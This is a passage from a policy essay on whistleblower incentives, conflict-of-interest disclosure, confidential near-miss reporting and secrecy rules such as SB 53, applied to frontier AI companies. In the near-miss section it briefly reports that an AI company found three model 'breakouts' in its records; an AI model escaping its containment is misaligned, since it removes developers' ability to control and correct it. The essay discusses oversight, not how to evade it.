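Research on corporate fraud suggests that the engineer would have valuable knowledge and good reason to stay quiet. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light, more than the SEC (7 per cent) or auditors (10 per cent). Journalists and industry-specific regulators also exposed many.

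In 82 per cent of the cases where the whistleblower's name was known, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important responsibilities as a result. These are the employees' own accounts, and they cover only cases that became public. Still, colleagues who read about them would have learned to expect the same if they spoke up.

Financial rewards seem to encourage people to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of what the government recovers. Such fraud is common in health care, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large and consistent with rewards having an effect.

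Companies can also pay people in ways that encourage silence. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more share options while they were misreporting their finances. The misreporting companies that gave more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. This does not prove that managers were buying silence, since companies with generous pay may have more contented staff. But whatever the managers intended, an employee with options loses money when bad news lowers the share price.

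AI employees often hold far more valuable shares than the staff in that study. A stock market listing, like Anthropic's in November, lets them sell shares that once tied them to the company, but bad news can then lower the value of their remaining shares within minutes.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to change these incentives in finance. It lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed to similar ones under state laws. They estimated that the new exposure reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so the estimate depends on indirect measures.

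The same formula would pay whistleblowers little under SB 53. A single violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, so it could never exceed the Dodd-Frank minimum for a reward. Even if the state collected three maximum penalties, a 30 per cent reward would be $900,000, less than half of what Kokotajlo risked. An AI whistleblower programme would need larger penalties or a separate source of money.

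Some AI employees could already use the SEC's whistleblower programme. A company that misled investors about the safety of its models might violate securities law, and the SEC also forbids agreements that prevent people from reporting to it. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company used such agreements. The programme would not help with a danger that the company had honestly described to its investors.

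### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also fail because people respond to it badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

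Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when recipients did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when the researchers disclosed it. Recipients discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse and they earned less. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once recipients had been warned, and that disclosure also gave them a reason to exaggerate further to offset the discount they expected.

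Readers of an AI safety report are in a similar position. If they learn that the company paid the reviewer, they know to be suspicious but don't know how much to adjust the report's conclusion. Real reviewers may exaggerate less because they have reputations to protect.

The effect can reverse when advisers are free to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often chose to avoid it, and gave better advice as a result. A rule that requires AI reviewers to publish their financial ties may therefore work best if reviewers can afford to refuse the money.

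Disclosing performance has a better record than disclosing conflicts of interest. In *The Impacts of the “Right to Know”* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied a US law that required water suppliers to report violations of drinking-water standards to their customers. Larger suppliers in Massachusetts had to mail the report to every customer, and their violations fell by 30 to 44 per cent. Customers could understand the reports and complain to an identifiable supplier, and the standards defined what counted as a violation. AI companies' safety reports seldom give readers such a clear standard.

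### Confidential reports, false alarms and necessary secrets

Aviation also has a programme through which pilots report near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA started the programme after the crash, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

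Pilots, controllers and mechanics report safety problems to NASA, whose staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, although it makes exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it is hard to measure how many accidents they have prevented. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is.

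AI companies also need to learn from each other's near misses. Anthropic found three breakouts in its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A neutral body could have passed on such a warning earlier, without waiting for a company to make an embarrassing public disclosure. But it would have more trouble than NASA hiding the source. NASA can disguise one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but with only six or seven frontier companies, employees might recognise a rival's model from a few technical details. Confidential reporting also suits honest mistakes better than deliberate wrongdoing, where a regulator would want to know who was responsible.

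A lower legal threshold would bring in more reports, and many would be wrong. An employee may see one alarming test and not know that another team has already fixed the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government office receives 200 reports a year and each takes an investigator two weeks to check. That would take about nine full-time investigators, who would cost $9 million at $1 million a year each. The office would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm by 0.009 percentage points, even if most of the reports turned out to be wrong.

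Acting on a false report would do much more harm than checking it. In the delayed-release example, a month's unnecessary delay costs $200 million, and a public accusation can ruin an innocent person's career. An office should therefore investigate in private before it orders a delay or names anyone, unless the danger is immediate.

Rewarding whistleblowers does not seem to produce mainly false alarms. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied False Claims Act lawsuits in places where court decisions had made rewards more or less attractive. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If most of the extra cases had been frivolous, that share should have fallen.

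Some true information should also stay secret for a time. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that their unreleased models had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods, because criminals could use the details before everyone had switched to safer systems. An employee who leaked the methods to prove how dangerous the models were would help those criminals.

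A company could also use this kind of secrecy to exaggerate a discovery and impress investors, or to hide an embarrassing failure by calling it too dangerous to discuss. In this case, the public did not have to take the companies' word for it. The companies had told the US government first, and Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

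SB 53 has no comparable check on what companies black out. Companies must justify their redactions and keep the originals, but the law does not require any official to compare the originals with the published versions. An official who regularly read a sample of the originals could find out whether companies were hiding dangerous details or only embarrassing ones. Companies could also agree with the government on a publication date for secrets that will stop being dangerous, such as a weakness in an algorithm that people are about to abandon, so that outsiders could eventually judge the decision to redact.
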